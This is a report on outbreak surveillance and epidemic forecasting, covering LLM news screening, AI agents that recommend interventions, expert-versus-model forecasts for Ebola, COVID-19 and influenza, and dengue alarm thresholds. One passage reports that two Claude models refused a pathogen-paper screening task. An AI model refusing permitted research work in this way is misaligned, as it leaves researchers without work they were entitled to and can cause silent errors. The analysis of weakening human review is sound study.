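| 1 health bulletin | Thursday | "Media reports" |

Suppose the chance of such an outbreak was 1% before the story appeared, and an article like this is twice as likely to appear if there is an outbreak as if there isn't. Ten independent articles would double the odds ten times, from 1:99 to 1,024:99, which is a probability of 91%. But if the other nine copied the first, they add no evidence, and the probability is only 2%.

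The analyst can spot the problem only if the screen shows details such as each article's publication time, the date of the supposed illness, the credited source and a link to the earliest version. Grouping near-identical articles would also help. Without the date of the illness, an old story that resurfaces can look like a new outbreak. The health bulletin is probably the most misleading of the ten because it looks official and its credit to "media reports" hides the original source. Once the analyst has traced everything to one resident, it would be useful to call the district health office, which could provide the first independent evidence.

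EIOS can receive the same story several times because it collects from other monitoring systems as well as from the original news sites. Software can help group the copies, but Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this is hard to automate fully. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, they worked with researchers who study terrorism to test AI on grouping news articles that described the same event. The AI found seven times as many of the matches as a simple method based on shared words, but it was still far from replacing experts.

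### Language models compared with human analysts

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read an article in context instead of matching keywords. They do well at the simple task of judging whether an article is relevant. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) compared several models with human coders on news about mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash. All the models' relevance labels closely matched the final human labels, with a kappa of at least 0.8 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The human coders did better, and older, simpler classifiers trained on labelled articles also beat the large language models.

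The test was much easier than outbreak screening, though, because 64% of the articles in the mpox collection were relevant, whereas under 3% of the items in Korea became signals. If a classifier had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 94% of the articles it flagged in the mpox collection would be relevant, compared with only about 21% at Korea's base rate.

Models have more trouble with details. Deiner and colleagues (2025) compared language models with eye-disease experts on real and invented social media posts about conjunctivitis outbreaks. In identifying the cause, GPT-4 had a specificity of 83% to 100% but a sensitivity of only 32% to 71%. On severity, the models agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. This is partly because severity is hard to judge from a post, and it makes an expert's label an unreliable standard for measuring a model's errors.

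The largest of these tests used scientific papers instead of news. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested five models on 16,248 papers about dangerous pathogens that experts had already labelled. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of relevant items a model found with the share of its selections that were right. A perfect score is 1. The best model scored 0.77 when screening titles and abstracts and 0.87 on full texts. No model averaged above 0.67 at extracting details from the papers. Stronger models have appeared since and would probably score higher.

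The researchers also tried two Claude models from the AI company Anthropic, but could not evaluate them because the models refused the task. In a news filter, such a refusal could become another error that nobody notices, unless the software passed the refused articles to a person. Reports about the most dangerous pathogens might be the most likely to be refused.

Evidence on time saved is more limited. In the study by Gu and colleagues, experts accepted 60% of the details that AI had extracted from news articles, and extraction took 25% less time. That is a useful saving, but experts still checked each detail.

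### AI agents that recommend what to do

AI agents are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps with little human direction. Some already help produce outbreak reports. *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* (Tseng, 2026) describes BEACON, a network that Boston University and the disease-tracking service HealthMap launched in 2025. Its agents extract facts, assess source credibility and outbreak severity, and draft a report. Editors then review and expand the draft before publication.

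In March 2026, Yang, Shan and colleagues proposed in *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* that agents also recommend interventions. In their hypothetical example, one agent detects a cluster of social media posts about severe coughs and dying poultry in a province, and links them to an unidentified virus in the wastewater. A second runs a simulation and estimates that each infected person could soon be infecting more than 2.5 others. A third drafts warnings for health officials and community workers. A fourth recommends closing live poultry markets in the district, moving antiviral drugs from a neighbouring province and screening travellers for fever. A person must approve the recommendations before anyone acts on them, and Yang and colleagues want the law to require this approval.

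The case for using agents rests on speed, volume and round-the-clock work. WHO (2026) wants every country to be able to detect and understand new threats within 24 hours by 2030, and an office that screens its board only on weekday mornings would struggle to do that. At the Robert Koch Institute, a signal typically took two days to get from the board into a report, or one day excluding days off. Agents could read through the weekend and have a draft ready on Monday. They could also cover far more than 56 sources. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which automated methods gave warnings about five to eight days earlier than conventional surveillance, although those studies tested only separate parts of the process. They also concede that politics and bureaucracy can delay a response however early the warning comes.

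A person who approves the result of a long chain of automated steps may have little left to check. If each of the four agents is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be right only 81% of the time. At the end, the official sees a ranked list of actions with citations to clinical protocols. The protocols may well support closing poultry markets during an outbreak of avian influenza, but they aren't evidence of an outbreak in this province. To check for one, the official would have to go back to the posts, the wastewater result and the assumptions in the simulation, which could use up much of the time the agents had saved.

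Using several agents does not necessarily provide independent checks. *ARIES* (2026), another system for monitoring outbreaks, has a manager agent that coordinates three others, which act as a medical scientist, a data analyst and a WHO intelligence officer. If all three rely on the same mistaken report, their agreement is another form of circular reporting.

The proposal could also cause experts to miss early warnings. To reduce false alarms, the agents would pass a signal to human experts only when several indicators supported it. A single credible report from a rural clinic might therefore never reach an analyst, and a rumour could be passed on because many sources had copied it. Yang and colleagues recognise the risk of circular reporting and call for rigorous tracking of where each signal originated.

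They also warn about automation bias and the gradual loss of expertise, and recommend regular exercises in which staff work without the agents. But they expect to give the agents more autonomy as confidence in them grows, which is in tension with mandatory oversight. If reviewers almost always approve the agents' advice, their approval could become a formality even while the rules still require it.

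One remedy is to involve people wherever they can add evidence, instead of only at the end. In the poultry example, an official could call the province's veterinary office before the simulation runs and ask whether birds are dying. The call might take a few hours, but it would test the claim that all the later steps depend on.

Yang and colleagues recommend first running the agents in shadow mode, alongside the existing system and without issuing warnings. This would show how often the agents are wrong. To find out whether officials would notice the mistakes, an agency would also have to plant known errors in the recommendations and count how many the officials approved.

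## Experts and models forecasting the spread of Ebola

Running a model in shadow mode shows how often its predictions are wrong, but not whether experts would have done better without it. Comparing the two requires collecting predictions from both before anyone knows the outcome. Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, did this near the end of the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which caused over 3,300 reported cases and over 2,100 deaths. Each month they asked people who worked on Ebola which health zones would have cases the following month, and used two models to forecast the same thing.

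The forecasts were also useful to planners of a vaccine trial, who were looking for areas that Ebola had not yet reached but probably would. A trial can measure a vaccine's efficacy only if some participants are later exposed to the virus. The forecasts covered December 2019 to March 2020, after a pilot round for November 2019. One sentence in the paper misprints the main dates as December 2024 to March 2025.

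### Twenty chips and two models

The researchers conducted 40 interviews with 15 experts. Eight of the experts worked for WHO, four for the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, two for Médecins Sans Frontières and one for the Congolese health ministry. In about half of the interviews, the expert was in the outbreak area or had been there within the past two weeks. Four of the experts had never been there.

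Each expert saw an interactive map with every zone's total cases and its cases in the past two weeks. The expert then placed 20 chips in on-screen bins for 0–1 cases, 2–4 cases, and so on up to 48–50. Each chip stood for a 5% probability, so an expert who put six chips in the lowest bin and 14 in the others was giving the zone a 70% chance of two or more cases. This method makes the probabilities add up to 100% and shows how unsure the expert is, but experts can't use it to express a probability between 0 and 5%.

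Each month, the experts interviewed all made forecasts for the same zones, which were those with recent cases plus Goma, the city where the international response was based. They could also nominate any other zone they thought had more than a 5% chance of a case.

The two models were statistical and mechanistic, and neither used machine learning. Both calculated the rate of new infections in a zone from recent cases there and in other zones:

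rate in zone *i* = γ × (recent cases in *i*) + α × (sum over other zones *j* of *w*ᵢⱼ × recent cases in *j*)

The weight *w*ᵢⱼ represents how strongly two zones are connected. In the gravity model, it is the product of their populations divided by a power of the distance between them, so infection spreads most between large, close zones. In the adjacency model, it is the product of their populations if the zones share a border and zero otherwise. Each month the researchers fitted γ, α and the exponent on distance to the previous 60 days of cases in 169 zones and simulated the coming month many times. A zone's predicted probability of having two or more cases was the share of simulations in which it did.

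Neither model included information about flooding, fighting or sick people's reluctance to go to a clinic. Experts might know about all three, which can interrupt or even reverse efforts to contain Ebola.

### Scoring a probability

The researchers used the Brier score because a forecast such as 70% is not simply right or wrong. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

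Three of the experts' average forecasts show how the score works. For December, they gave the zone of Mabalako an 82% chance of two or more cases, and it had 38. The score is (0.82 − 1)², or 0.03. They gave Mandima a 72% chance, and it had no cases, for a score of 0.52. For January, they gave Beni a 0% chance of 20 or more cases, and it had 22, for a score of 1. None of the eight experts interviewed that month seems to have placed a chip on 20 or more cases, since a single chip would have raised the average to 0.6%.

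Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by reporting 100%.

Brier scores for different events are hard to compare because it is easy to score well on rare events. From December to March, the experts' shared lists contained 27 zone forecasts. By the case counts in the paper, about seven of these zones had two or more cases and two had 20 or more. A forecaster who always answered 0% would have scored about 0.26 at the lower threshold and 0.07 at the higher one. The rarity of high case counts probably explains much of why both the experts and the models scored better at higher thresholds.

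### Where the experts and models differed

Overall, the experts' average forecast and the models were about equally accurate. At the lowest threshold, two cases, the models did better in four of the five months, and the gravity model had the best overall score of any forecaster. The results were closer at six, ten and 20 cases.

March was the exception. No zone had any cases, and the experts largely expected this. They gave Beni the highest risk, at 33%, and only one expert gave any zone more than a 50% chance of reaching two cases. Both models did badly. The gravity model, which had been the best forecaster in February at the two-case threshold, ranked above only one expert. A model that extrapolates from the past 60 days would have projected further cases from Beni's nine in February, while people in contact with the response may have known that it was ending the epidemic.

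Over the whole study, the experts were also consistently miscalibrated, expecting too many zones to have at least two cases and too few to have at least 20. Twelve of the 15 experts shared this bias, while the models had no consistent bias in either direction. The researchers measured bias by adding up each forecaster's probabilities for a threshold and subtracting the number of zones that reached it. In February, for example, the experts gave Beni about a 70% chance and Mabalako about 60%, which adds up to 1.3 zones, but only Beni had cases.

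Munday and colleagues suggest that the experts were overcautious about the virus spreading but confident that the response would contain it quickly. This view was reasonable because earlier introductions into new zones had often ended after a few cases. But planners who relied on it would mistakenly send teams to quiet zones such as Mandima and leave the team in Beni prepared for a smaller outbreak than the one it faced.

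A planner with few teams needs the correct order of zones by risk more than exact probabilities, and the models ranked zones slightly better than the experts did. For January, the models ranked Beni above Mandima for the risk of at least six cases and of at least ten, while the experts ranked Mandima higher. Beni had 22 cases and Mandima had none. Most of the models' advantage came from the gravity model, since the adjacency model sometimes ranked zones worse than the experts did.

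The comparison was somewhat unfair to the experts. The models used data up to the last day of the month, but the interviews took place several days, and sometimes up to two weeks, earlier. The study also covered only the end of the epidemic, when "no cases" was usually the right answer. The results might differ at the peak of an outbreak or in its early weeks, when a model has little data to fit.

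### Zones that were not on the list

The vaccine trial had to anticipate where Ebola would appear next, and the forecasts closest to that question were those for the zones that experts could nominate. Only two of these zones, Butembo and Katwa, later reached two cases, both in December. Two of the ten experts interviewed had nominated them, each giving a 50% chance. If the other eight are counted as 0%, the average forecast for each zone was 10%. Seven experts had nominated Oicha, which did not reach two cases.

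In January, six of the eight experts nominated Butembo, but this time it stayed below the threshold. They may have relied on the latest cases, much as a model does. The two experts who were right in December would have been hard to identify in advance, because no expert did consistently well across the study.

The researchers also compared the experts with the models across all the modelled zones outside the main list. They gave a probability of 0% to each zone that an expert had not nominated and rounded any model forecast below 5% down to 0%. The experts' average then beat both models every month. Most zones had no cases, so the main way to lose points was to predict cases in too many of them.

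### Pooling a model and an expert

Munday and colleagues also tested a mixed forecast that weighted the experts as a group and the models equally. For zones on the main list, adding the models improved the experts' forecast at the two-case threshold, but for zones outside the list it made the forecast worse.

The pooled probability depends on the formula. Suppose a model gives a zone a 0.2 probability of cases and an expert gives it 0.7. The simplest formula averages the probabilities, giving 0.45. Another averages the log-odds, the natural logarithms of the odds. The odds are the probability of cases divided by the probability of no cases, so they are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for the model and 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 for the expert. Their logarithms are −1.39 and 0.85, and the average, −0.27, converts back to a probability of about 0.43.

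| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if the zone has cases | Brier score if it has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Expert | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Whether or not the zone has cases, one of the two original forecasts scores better than either pooled forecast. Pooling protects against a large error when nobody knows in advance whether to trust the model or the expert. If the zone has cases, the averaged probability scores about 0.30, while the two original forecasts score 0.365 on average. If it has none, the scores are 0.20 and 0.265.

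In both cases, the gain is 0.0625, a quarter of the squared difference between the two forecasts. The same rule holds over many forecasts, so the averaged forecast always scores at least as well as its members do on average. It beats the better member only if the members' average squared disagreement is more than twice the gap between their scores. If an expert scores 0.10 and a model 0.14, they must typically disagree by more than about 28 percentage points for the average to beat the expert. If a model is clearly worse than the expert and makes similar forecasts, averaging the two will do worse than using the expert's forecasts alone.

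Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds differ most when somebody is certain. A probability of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so averaging log-odds would have kept the forecast of 20 or more cases in Beni at 0%, whatever the models predicted. Averaging the probabilities, as the researchers did, would have given half the models' estimate. An agency that uses chips and log-odds must first replace 0% with a small probability, and its choice will affect the result.

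### Counting the model twice

Pooling works best if the expert states a probability before seeing the model's. If the expert in the example starts at 0.7, sees the model's 0.2 and compromises on 0.45, averaging that with the model's forecast gives 0.325. The expert's original view then has a quarter of the weight and the model's forecast has three-quarters, although the formula appears to weight them equally. Anyone reading the record later would also see two forecasts that seem to support each other.

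The model results in the Ebola study were available on an online dashboard, and Munday and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have taken them into account. If so, the expert forecasts were partly based on the models, and the true difference between expert and model forecasts could be larger than the study found.

Experts who have never seen a model's output may still rely on the same evidence as the model. In Congo, both the experts and the models used the recent case counts. How to combine two forecasts depends on whether they share their evidence. Suppose a zone has a 10% base rate, and both the model and the expert raise it to 50%. If both relied on the same case counts, 50% is still the best estimate. If the expert instead relied on separate evidence, such as a report that contacts of a patient had moved there, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by nine. Together they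 turn odds of 1 to 9 into 9 to 1, or 90%. Averaging the forecasts gives 50% in both cases, which is too low when the evidence is separate.

Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured how similar the errors were among models from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combines forecasts from many teams into an ensemble. The errors had an average correlation of about 0.60, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. If models are equally accurate and unbiased and their errors are this correlated, averaging 28 of them reduces error about as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones. The ensemble's error was 66% of the error of a simple baseline that assumes the latest figure will continue, and the best single model's was 67%.

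However, Dudley and Eisenberg overstate how much independent models would improve a forecast. They calculate that 28 independent models, each only 5% better than the baseline, would together be 97% better. Averaging divides the variance of the error by 28, but it divides the typical size of the error only by the square root of 28, so the improvement would be about 82%. Their main point still holds, because even 82% is far more than the 34% the ensemble achieved.

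For the same reason, a fairly inaccurate forecast can be worth adding to an ensemble. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) examined a model that predicted deaths from earlier cases. Two weeks ahead, its error was 22% higher than the ensemble's, yet adding it would have improved the ensemble at every forecast horizon. An agency that judges its experts only by their individual accuracy could likewise dismiss someone whose errors offset the model's.

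### People and models on COVID-19

Bosse and colleagues mainly set out to compare people's forecasts with those of models. For 21 weeks from October 2020, researchers and volunteers predicted national cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. The study used the weighted interval score, which penalises predicted ranges that are too wide or miss the true figure, so lower scores are better. For predictions two weeks ahead, the people's pooled forecast scored 11% better than the model ensemble on cases (a ratio of 0.89) and 26% worse on deaths (1.26).

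Human forecasters had more of an advantage over models in predicting COVID-19 cases than deaths, probably because future cases depend on events people read about in the news, while near-term deaths depend largely on past infections. In November 2020, Germany began a partial lockdown and changed its criteria for testing. No forecast predicted the resulting turn in cases, but the human forecasts adjusted fastest. A model can calculate the delay before death and the share of patients who die more reliably than a person can guess them.

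Later studies did not confirm this pattern, which would have helped in deciding when to trust experts. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 90 participants over 13 weeks in 2021. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) compared US forecasts from members of two prediction websites with those of the Forecast Hub. In the table, a figure below 1 means people had less error than the models.

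| Forecasts | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland, 2020–21 | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| UK, 2021, ordinary scale | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| UK, 2021, logarithmic scale | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| US, 2021, average percentage error | 1.02 | 0.70 |

The UK and US results on deaths show the opposite, although each study was small. The US comparison had only six forecasts each for cases and deaths. The UK results also depend on the scale. Missing 200,000 cases by 20,000 counts ten times as much as missing 20,000 by 2,000 on the ordinary scale, but about the same on the logarithmic scale. The people tended to predict more cases than the models did, which worsened their scores on the ordinary scale when cases unexpectedly peaked in July, but improved them on the logarithmic scale while cases were rising. An agency should choose the scale that fits its decision before it compares people with models. Hospital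 managers worried about running out of beds, for example, may care most about absolute numbers at the peak.

A more consistent finding is that people were overconfident about cases. In Germany and Poland, people's ranges were meant to contain the true number of cases 90% of the time, but did so only 55% of the time for forecasts two weeks ahead and 38% for forecasts four weeks ahead. The models were also overconfident, but less so. Widening people's ranges by a fixed amount before pooling them might help.

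*Chimeric forecasting* used the same US surveys to combine forecasts from people and models, and the joint forecasts improved on the models only for cases. In all six surveys, the middle estimates of cases from people and models were either both too high or both too low. Their average fell between them, so it couldn't be closer to the truth than the better one, but it could still improve on the models because people were closer more often. Missing answers were also a practical problem. By the models' deadline, the average participant had missed 71% of the forecasts, compared with 34% for the average model, and the researchers had to fill the gaps with estimates.

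### Public health officials on influenza

Hoyt and colleagues surveyed 114 US officials and modellers about the 2024–25 influenza season and compared their forecasts with an especially weak model, a smoothed curve drawn through the figures from a few past seasons. One of these was 2021–22, when Pennsylvania's influenza admissions peaked at only 200, which probably explains why the model gave a 21% chance of a peak that low or lower. Several officials cited COVID-19's effect on earlier influenza seasons when explaining their forecasts, so they had grounds to treat those seasons as unusual.

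The officials' survey answers don't show that they predicted the mix of influenza strains well, although they supposedly gave a 25% probability to the correct range. Officials gave the probability that a strain called H3 would dominate the season. To compare these answers with the model, the researchers treated them as forecasts of the percentage of cases that would be H3. But an official who answered 40% may have thought that H3 would probably cause either a small minority or a large majority of cases, not 40% of them.

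CDC also publishes its experts' expectations before each winter. In August 2025, they predicted that combined peak hospital admissions for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus would be within 20% of the previous winter's. The *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the peak was about 15% lower, so this prediction was right. However, the experts expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar or higher, and it fell by half. CDC's COVID-19 scenario model also overestimated that peak. Agreement between the experts and the model did little to prevent error here, perhaps because both drew on how earlier variants had behaved.

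### Current AI forecasting systems

The models in the older comparisons are no longer the best available. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system that uses a large language model to write, test and repeatedly improve forecasting programs, then combines the resulting models into an ensemble. In the 2025–26 season, its real-time forecasts matched or beat CDC's ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. The forecasts covered every US state up to four weeks ahead, according to Google Research (2026).

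Real-time testing matters because a test on past data made an earlier version of Google's system look more accurate than it was. Its error was 11% lower than that of CDC's COVID-19 ensemble, but Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced almost all of this gain to hospital figures that agencies had corrected after the original forecasts. The two systems were equally accurate where the latest figure had changed by no more than 1%. Where it had changed by more than 25%, Google's error was 31% lower, because its system had the corrected figure and CDC's did not. The later version was tested in real time, without this advantage, and Bracher and Funk report that it topped the leaderboards for all three diseases.

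The Google system's success is a change from the recent past. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that machine-learning models had no consistent advantage in the US influenza challenge, and that CDC's ensemble was among the best forecasts every year. People only roughly matched such ensembles on COVID-19, so they would probably find the Google system harder to beat. Martinson and colleagues tested it against ensembles of models, but not against a panel of experts.

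Other recent work suggests that the best method depends on the task. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, compared several kinds of neural network for forecasting influenza. Training a model on other data first helped most with forecasts several weeks ahead, especially if those data came from processes similar to influenza. *EpiGuard* (2026), an AI agent for outbreak warnings, chooses from a pool of forecasting models for each task. In one case study, its forecasts picked up a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official outbreak notice, but a single case does not show how often it would raise false alarms.

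Sudden changes in an epidemic are still hard to forecast. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) warned that its ensemble, which combined 37 forecasts that week, had lost accuracy when admissions changed quickly. Many models simply extend the current trend. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, added a correction that slows predicted growth as fewer people are left to infect. The correction reduced error in past forecasts from the US COVID-19 ensemble by about 5% overall and 10% around peaks. An expert who knows that schools have just closed may be able to add useful information when trends change suddenly, as the people forecasting Germany's cases did in November 2020.

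Forecasting Ebola by health zone also differs from forecasting influenza in US states, where models can learn from years of weekly data. In June 2026, during a new Ebola outbreak in Central Africa, CDC published computer-generated scenarios ranging from 10,000 to more than 20,000 cases (Stobbe, *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20,000 cases*, 2026). By late October, Congo had passed 10,000 confirmed cases (ABC News, *Experts warn of wider spread as Ebola outbreak reaches plateau*, 2026). That total is within CDC's range, but the scenarios depended on how quickly health workers isolated patients. They also covered the outbreak as a whole, so a planner could not use them to decide which zone to visit first.

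### Forecasting is not reviewing

None of these studies measures how well experts review a model's output. The experts in Congo made their own forecasts from a case map, whereas a reviewer starts with the model's number and has to notice when it is wrong. Someone could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. A person who knew only that the epidemic was ending could have said little about the order of the zones in December, but could have corrected both models in March. A good forecaster might still accept a wrong number from a model, as people have done in experiments with faulty risk scores.

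In these studies, the task most like expert review of a model was a second task in the UK forecasting tournament. Participants saw a model's estimate of how many people each infected person would infect, and could adjust it. Software then turned the adjusted estimate into forecasts of cases and deaths. Participants could preview how their changes affected the case forecast, and they did about as well as when they forecast cases directly. They could not preview the death forecast or change the assumed death rate, and their error for deaths was about twice that of the model ensemble. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the results suggest that experts who adjust a model should be able to see how each change affects the final forecast.

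Adding one step to the Ebola interviews could test expert review of a model's forecast. After an expert had placed the 20 chips, the interviewer could show the model's forecast and ask the expert to place them again. Scoring both placements would show whether seeing the model's forecast had helped, and the first placement could still be pooled as an independent forecast.

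## Dengue warnings and the threshold for action

A forecast gives a health agency a probability, and the agency must decide how high that probability has to be to justify action. Programmes against dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes, face this decision every week of the season. Clearing breeding sites and spraying work best before cases climb, so an officer who waits for certainty will usually act too late, but responding to every warning will soon leave the programme short of staff and insecticide.

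The Early Warning and Response System for climate-sensitive diseases (EWARS-csd) is a tool for making this decision routinely. It succeeds the dengue spreadsheet that districts in Brazil, Malaysia and Mexico tested. The Special Programme for Research and Training in Tropical Diseases (TDR), which WHO hosts, developed both with partner countries. According to TDR's *Early Warning and Response System for dengue outbreaks in Mexico* (2023), 17 countries were implementing EWARS-csd by 2023.

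### From weather to alarm

The tool starts by defining an outbreak. It takes the number of dengue cases that a district usually has at that time of year and adds a margin:

outbreak threshold = usual weekly cases + *z* × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much weekly counts normally vary, and the user chooses *z*. If a district usually has 10 hospital cases in a given week, with a standard deviation of 4, a *z* of 1 puts the threshold at 14 cases and a *z* of 2.5 puts it at 20.

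Next, a regression model predicts case numbers from temperature and rainfall in earlier weeks, adjusting for season and place. In *Early warning and response system for dengue outbreaks*, Sanchez Tejeda, Benitez Valladares and colleagues (2023) identify it as a distributed lag non-linear model. "Distributed lag" means the weather in each past week can have its own effect, since mosquitoes need time to breed and the virus needs time to spread. "Non-linear" means the effect can change direction. For instance, more rain creates more breeding sites, but a flood washes the larvae away.

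The model gives a range of possible case counts instead of a single number. If the outbreak threshold is 20 cases and the model gives a 30% chance of more than 20, the probability of an outbreak is 30%. The tool raises an alarm when this probability passes a second threshold, the alarm threshold.

National and local staff have separate dashboards. WHO's *The Early Warning and Response System (EWARS) for Dengue Outbreaks* (2018), a guide to the previous version, explains how they divide the work. About once a year, national staff load several years of data, try out settings and decide which to use in each district. Every week, local staff enter the latest cases and weather. Their dashboard then plots the cases and the outbreak probability against the two thresholds and recommends a response. Local staff are the most likely to know about a problem such as a broken rain gauge, but they cannot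 change the settings and can only decide whether to believe the alarm.

The table lists the main settings. The first three apply to both versions, and the last three come from the 2018 guide. EWARS-csd has fewer settings overall.

| Setting | What it controls | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| *z* | How many cases count as an outbreak | Fewer weeks count as outbreaks |
| Lag or prediction distance | Weeks between the warning signs and the expected outbreak | More time to prepare, with accuracy that may rise or fall |
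| End of the run-in period | Where the data for building the model stop and the test data begin | More data to learn from, less to test on |
| Alarm threshold | The probability that sets off an alarm | Fewer false alarms, more missed outbreaks |
| Outbreak length | Consecutive weeks above the outbreak threshold that make an outbreak | Short spikes no longer count |
| Alarm window | Weeks of weather that the tool averages | A single odd week matters less |

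Raising either the alarm threshold or *z* can reduce the number of alarms. A higher alarm threshold makes the tool slower to warn of the same outbreaks, whereas a higher *z* changes which weeks count as outbreaks. Raising *z* can therefore improve a district's accuracy figures without improving the forecast of cases.

### Four levels of response

A single alarm leads to no action, and the response grows only if alarms continue in consecutive weeks. *Validation of the Early Warning and Response System (EWARS) for dengue outbreaks* (Benitez-Valladares, Kroeger and colleagues, 2021) lists the measures that Mexico assigned to each level of response.

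| Alarms in a row | Response | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | None | No extra measures |
| 2 | Initial | Inform authorities and hospital outbreak teams, update maps and inventories, focus mosquito control on areas with a history of high transmission |
| 3 | Early | Convene emergency committees, mobilise the public, kill adult mosquitoes around known cases |
| 4 or more | Late or emergency | Carry out the full contingency plan |

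More than three consecutive weeks of actual outbreak also start the late response, whatever the model predicts.

The initial measures cost little, and nobody needs to undo them if the outbreak never comes. They leave local staff a week or more to phone clinics, check the rainfall record or inspect ovitraps, the small water containers that programmes use to count mosquito eggs. A weak prediction is good enough to start this kind of work, but would be a poor basis for an irreversible measure such as culling a herd.

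Consecutive alarms share most of their evidence, so WHO's guide is only partly right that the chance of wasting resources falls with each further alarm. If the tool averages the weather over four weeks, this week's average and last week's have three weeks in common. A faulty rain gauge could therefore produce four alarms in a row and set off the full contingency plan. Officials would probably learn more by calling a clinic after the second alarm than from the third and fourth alarms together.

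Waiting for more alarms also uses up warning time. In one of the guide's examples, the tool predicts outbreaks two weeks ahead, so an alarm in week 7 predicts an outbreak in week 9. The early response starts at the third alarm in a row, which would also come in week 9. If the tool predicted outbreaks 12 weeks ahead, the same wait would still leave 10 weeks of warning.

### When acting is worth its cost

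The simplest rule for acting compares two expected costs. Let *C* be the cost of a response, *L* the loss from an outbreak and *p* the probability of one, and assume for now that the response prevents the whole loss. Acting costs *C* whether or not the outbreak comes. Doing nothing costs *L* if it comes and nothing otherwise, an average of *p* × *L*. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

*p* > *C* / *L*

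If a spraying campaign costs $20,000 and an outbreak would cost $100,000, the officer should spray when the probability of an outbreak exceeds 20%. Doing nothing costs $30,000 on average when the probability is 30%, which is more than the campaign, but only $10,000 when it is 10%. Most campaigns launched at probabilities just above 20% will turn out to have been unnecessary, but launching them still costs less on average than doing nothing.

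A real campaign prevents only a share *e* of the loss, so acting saves *p* × *e* × *L* on average, and the threshold becomes *C* / (*e* × *L*).

| Share of the loss prevented | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| Less than 20% | Never |

Even with a perfect forecast, an officer could therefore waste money on a response that does not work. Benitez-Valladares and colleagues found no apparent link between outdoor fogging and whether Mexican districts had outbreaks. They suggest that the method may be weak or that staff may have carried it out badly. The rule is as sensitive to a response's effectiveness as to the probability of an outbreak, and effectiveness is often harder to estimate.

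The officer can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to inspect before spraying. Suppose the probability of an outbreak is 30% and the campaign prevents half the loss. Spraying at once costs $35,000 on average, including the loss it fails to prevent, while doing nothing costs $30,000, so doing nothing is the better of the two. But if a $2,000 inspection could reveal whether an outbreak was coming, inspecting first and spraying only if necessary would cost $23,000 on average. The inspection takes time, and a later campaign may work less well, but inspecting first would still beat doing nothing as long as the delayed campaign prevented more than about 27% of the loss. A real inspection would sometimes give the wrong answer, which would reduce the saving.

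### When the stated probability is wrong

The rule works only if the model is well calibrated. The threshold for the fully effective campaign is 20%. If the model gives 30% in weeks when outbreaks follow only 10% of the time, the officer spends $20,000 to avoid an average loss of $10,000. If the model gives 10% when the true figure is 30%, the officer does nothing and loses an average of $30,000, which is $10,000 more than the campaign would have cost.

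WHO's guide to EWARS reports that the best alarm threshold is often between 0.05 and 0.2, and it treats a positive predictive value of 50% as the lowest acceptable figure. Yet if the probabilities were well calibrated, alarms just above 0.05 would be right only about one time in 20. Either most alarms come at much higher probabilities, or the stated probabilities are too low. An officer should find out which before comparing the displayed probability with *C* / *L*. For example, if *C* / *L* is 0.2 and past data show that outbreaks followed a fifth of the time when the model gave 8%, the officer should act at 8%.

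Positive predictive value cannot replace this check, because it is an average over all alarms. Suppose five alarms each have a 90% chance of being right and five each have a 10% chance. The positive predictive value is 50%, which is above the 20% threshold, but the five alarms with a 10% chance are below it and not worth acting on.

### Eleven municipalities in Colombia

*Enabling countries to manage outbreaks* (2024) tested EWARS-csd on data from 2015 to 2020 for 11 municipalities in the Colombian states of Bolívar and Cesar. The median sensitivity was 97% and the median positive predictive value was 75%. The lowest sensitivity in any municipality was 80%, and the lowest positive predictive value was 60%.

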